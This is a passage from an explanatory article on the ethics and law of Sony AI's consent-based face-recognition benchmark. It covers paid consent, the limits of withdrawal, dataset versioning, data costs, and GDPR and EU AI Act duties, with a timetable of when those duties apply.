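A benchmark made with consent can still be used to test models trained on data collected without it. Sony used photographs of consenting people to evaluate ArcFace, which had been trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset whose subjects had not been asked for consent.

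### How free a paid choice is

The benchmark covers 81 countries or areas, but 71.5 per cent of its images come from economies the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, such as India and Kenya, and only 11.5 per cent come from high-income ones. Most image datasets overrepresent Europeans and Americans, so this corrects an imbalance, but it also means that a rich company collected most of the images in places where a few dollars matter more.

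Needing the money can make an offer hard to refuse, but that alone does not make the consent coerced, and nobody threatened the participants. Lower pay would have made refusing easier, but it would have been worse for those who accepted. A better reason for concern is that the payment is small and happens once, while a published face stays public. Someone who was short of money in 2023 may see things differently ten years later.

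Sony lets people keep their pay if they withdraw from its benchmark, so they can change their minds without having to repay the money. It has promised to honour withdrawals for as long as the benchmark is publicly available, but this helps only people who remember the project and know whom to contact.

Paid consent also covers only the individuals who gave it. The labels let anyone publish findings about people of, say, East African ancestry, and no group had a say in whether to allow that. Indigenous data sovereignty would require giving an Indigenous people that say. But it is hard to see who could have spoken for a category that broad, and a test for bias is more likely than most research to benefit the groups it describes.

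### What revocation can reach

Sony can delete its own copy of a picture and tell registered users to do the same, but it has no way to check that they have. Anyone with a valid email address who accepts the terms gets immediate access. Copies can remain with users who ignore the message or with colleagues who got the files from a registered user.

Sony AI allows its benchmark to be used for training only in tools that reduce bias. If users follow this rule, few models will have learned from a picture that is later withdrawn. Pictures of people in MS-Celeb-1M, by contrast, have been used to train many models that nobody can now correct.

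Replacing pictures causes a smaller problem for the science, because scores from before and after a withdrawal come from different images. If Sony replaced 50 images, a program's overall accuracy could change by at most half a percentage point. But Sony also divides the people pictured into 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine images, so replacing one could change the accuracy for that group by 11 points. Researchers would need to report which version of the dataset they used.

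### Testing and training

Ten thousand photographs are enough for many tests but far too few to train a modern face-recognition system. At $30 per published image, a collection of 10 million pictures, the size of MS-Celeb-1M, would cost about $300 million. Pictures without people are cheaper. GeoDE, a set of photographs of objects from around the world, cost $1.08 per image.

Two of the dataset makers whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had responded by turning to smaller sets for evaluation, and one doubted that people would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who leads Sony's project, hopes for a compromise in which developers learn to train on less data while others find cheaper ways to collect it with consent. She says the team left out children because of the complications for their privacy and rights, so the benchmark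 cannot show whether a program fails on children's faces.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers data about any identifiable living person, including recognisable photographs, even public ones. Anyone who uses such data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but a university might instead rely on a task in the public interest, and a company on its "legitimate interests", if these outweigh the harm to the people concerned.

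If a dataset maker relies on consent, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so a researcher would not have to retract results already published.

The rules are looser for research. People may consent to an area of research when its exact purpose is not yet known, and researchers may generally reuse data collected for another reason if they have proper safeguards. If they got the data from someone other than the people it describes, they need not notify each person when that would take disproportionate effort.

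The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. Using such data is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, research under a law that provides safeguards, or the person having "manifestly made public" the information. The last exception would not cover a picture posted by a friend. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software measures the face in a way that allows identification. Sony's benchmark records ancestry and is offered for testing face verification, so explicit consent was the safest exception to rely on.

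Besides banning untargeted face scraping, the EU's AI Act sets data rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people by their faces. Companies that provide these systems must manage the data they use for training, validation and testing. This includes recording where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A provider that tests such a system on a benchmark must therefore know the benchmark's history. The act's list of required technical documents uses the word "datasheets".

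These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the later dates shown in the table.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A legal ground for using personal data, and an additional exception for sensitive data | 25 May 2018 |
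| AI Act, general-purpose models | A public summary of the content used for training | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Records of the data's origin and original purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

On that timetable, no provider of a high-risk system has to keep these records yet in December 2026. The act has an exemption for scientific research, so a university that publishes a benchmark would often have no such duty, and a company that later used the benchmark would have to reconstruct its history. A provider could meet this part of the act by stating accurately that its pictures came from the web and that nobody had asked the people in them for permission, but it would then have to justify that under the GDPR.
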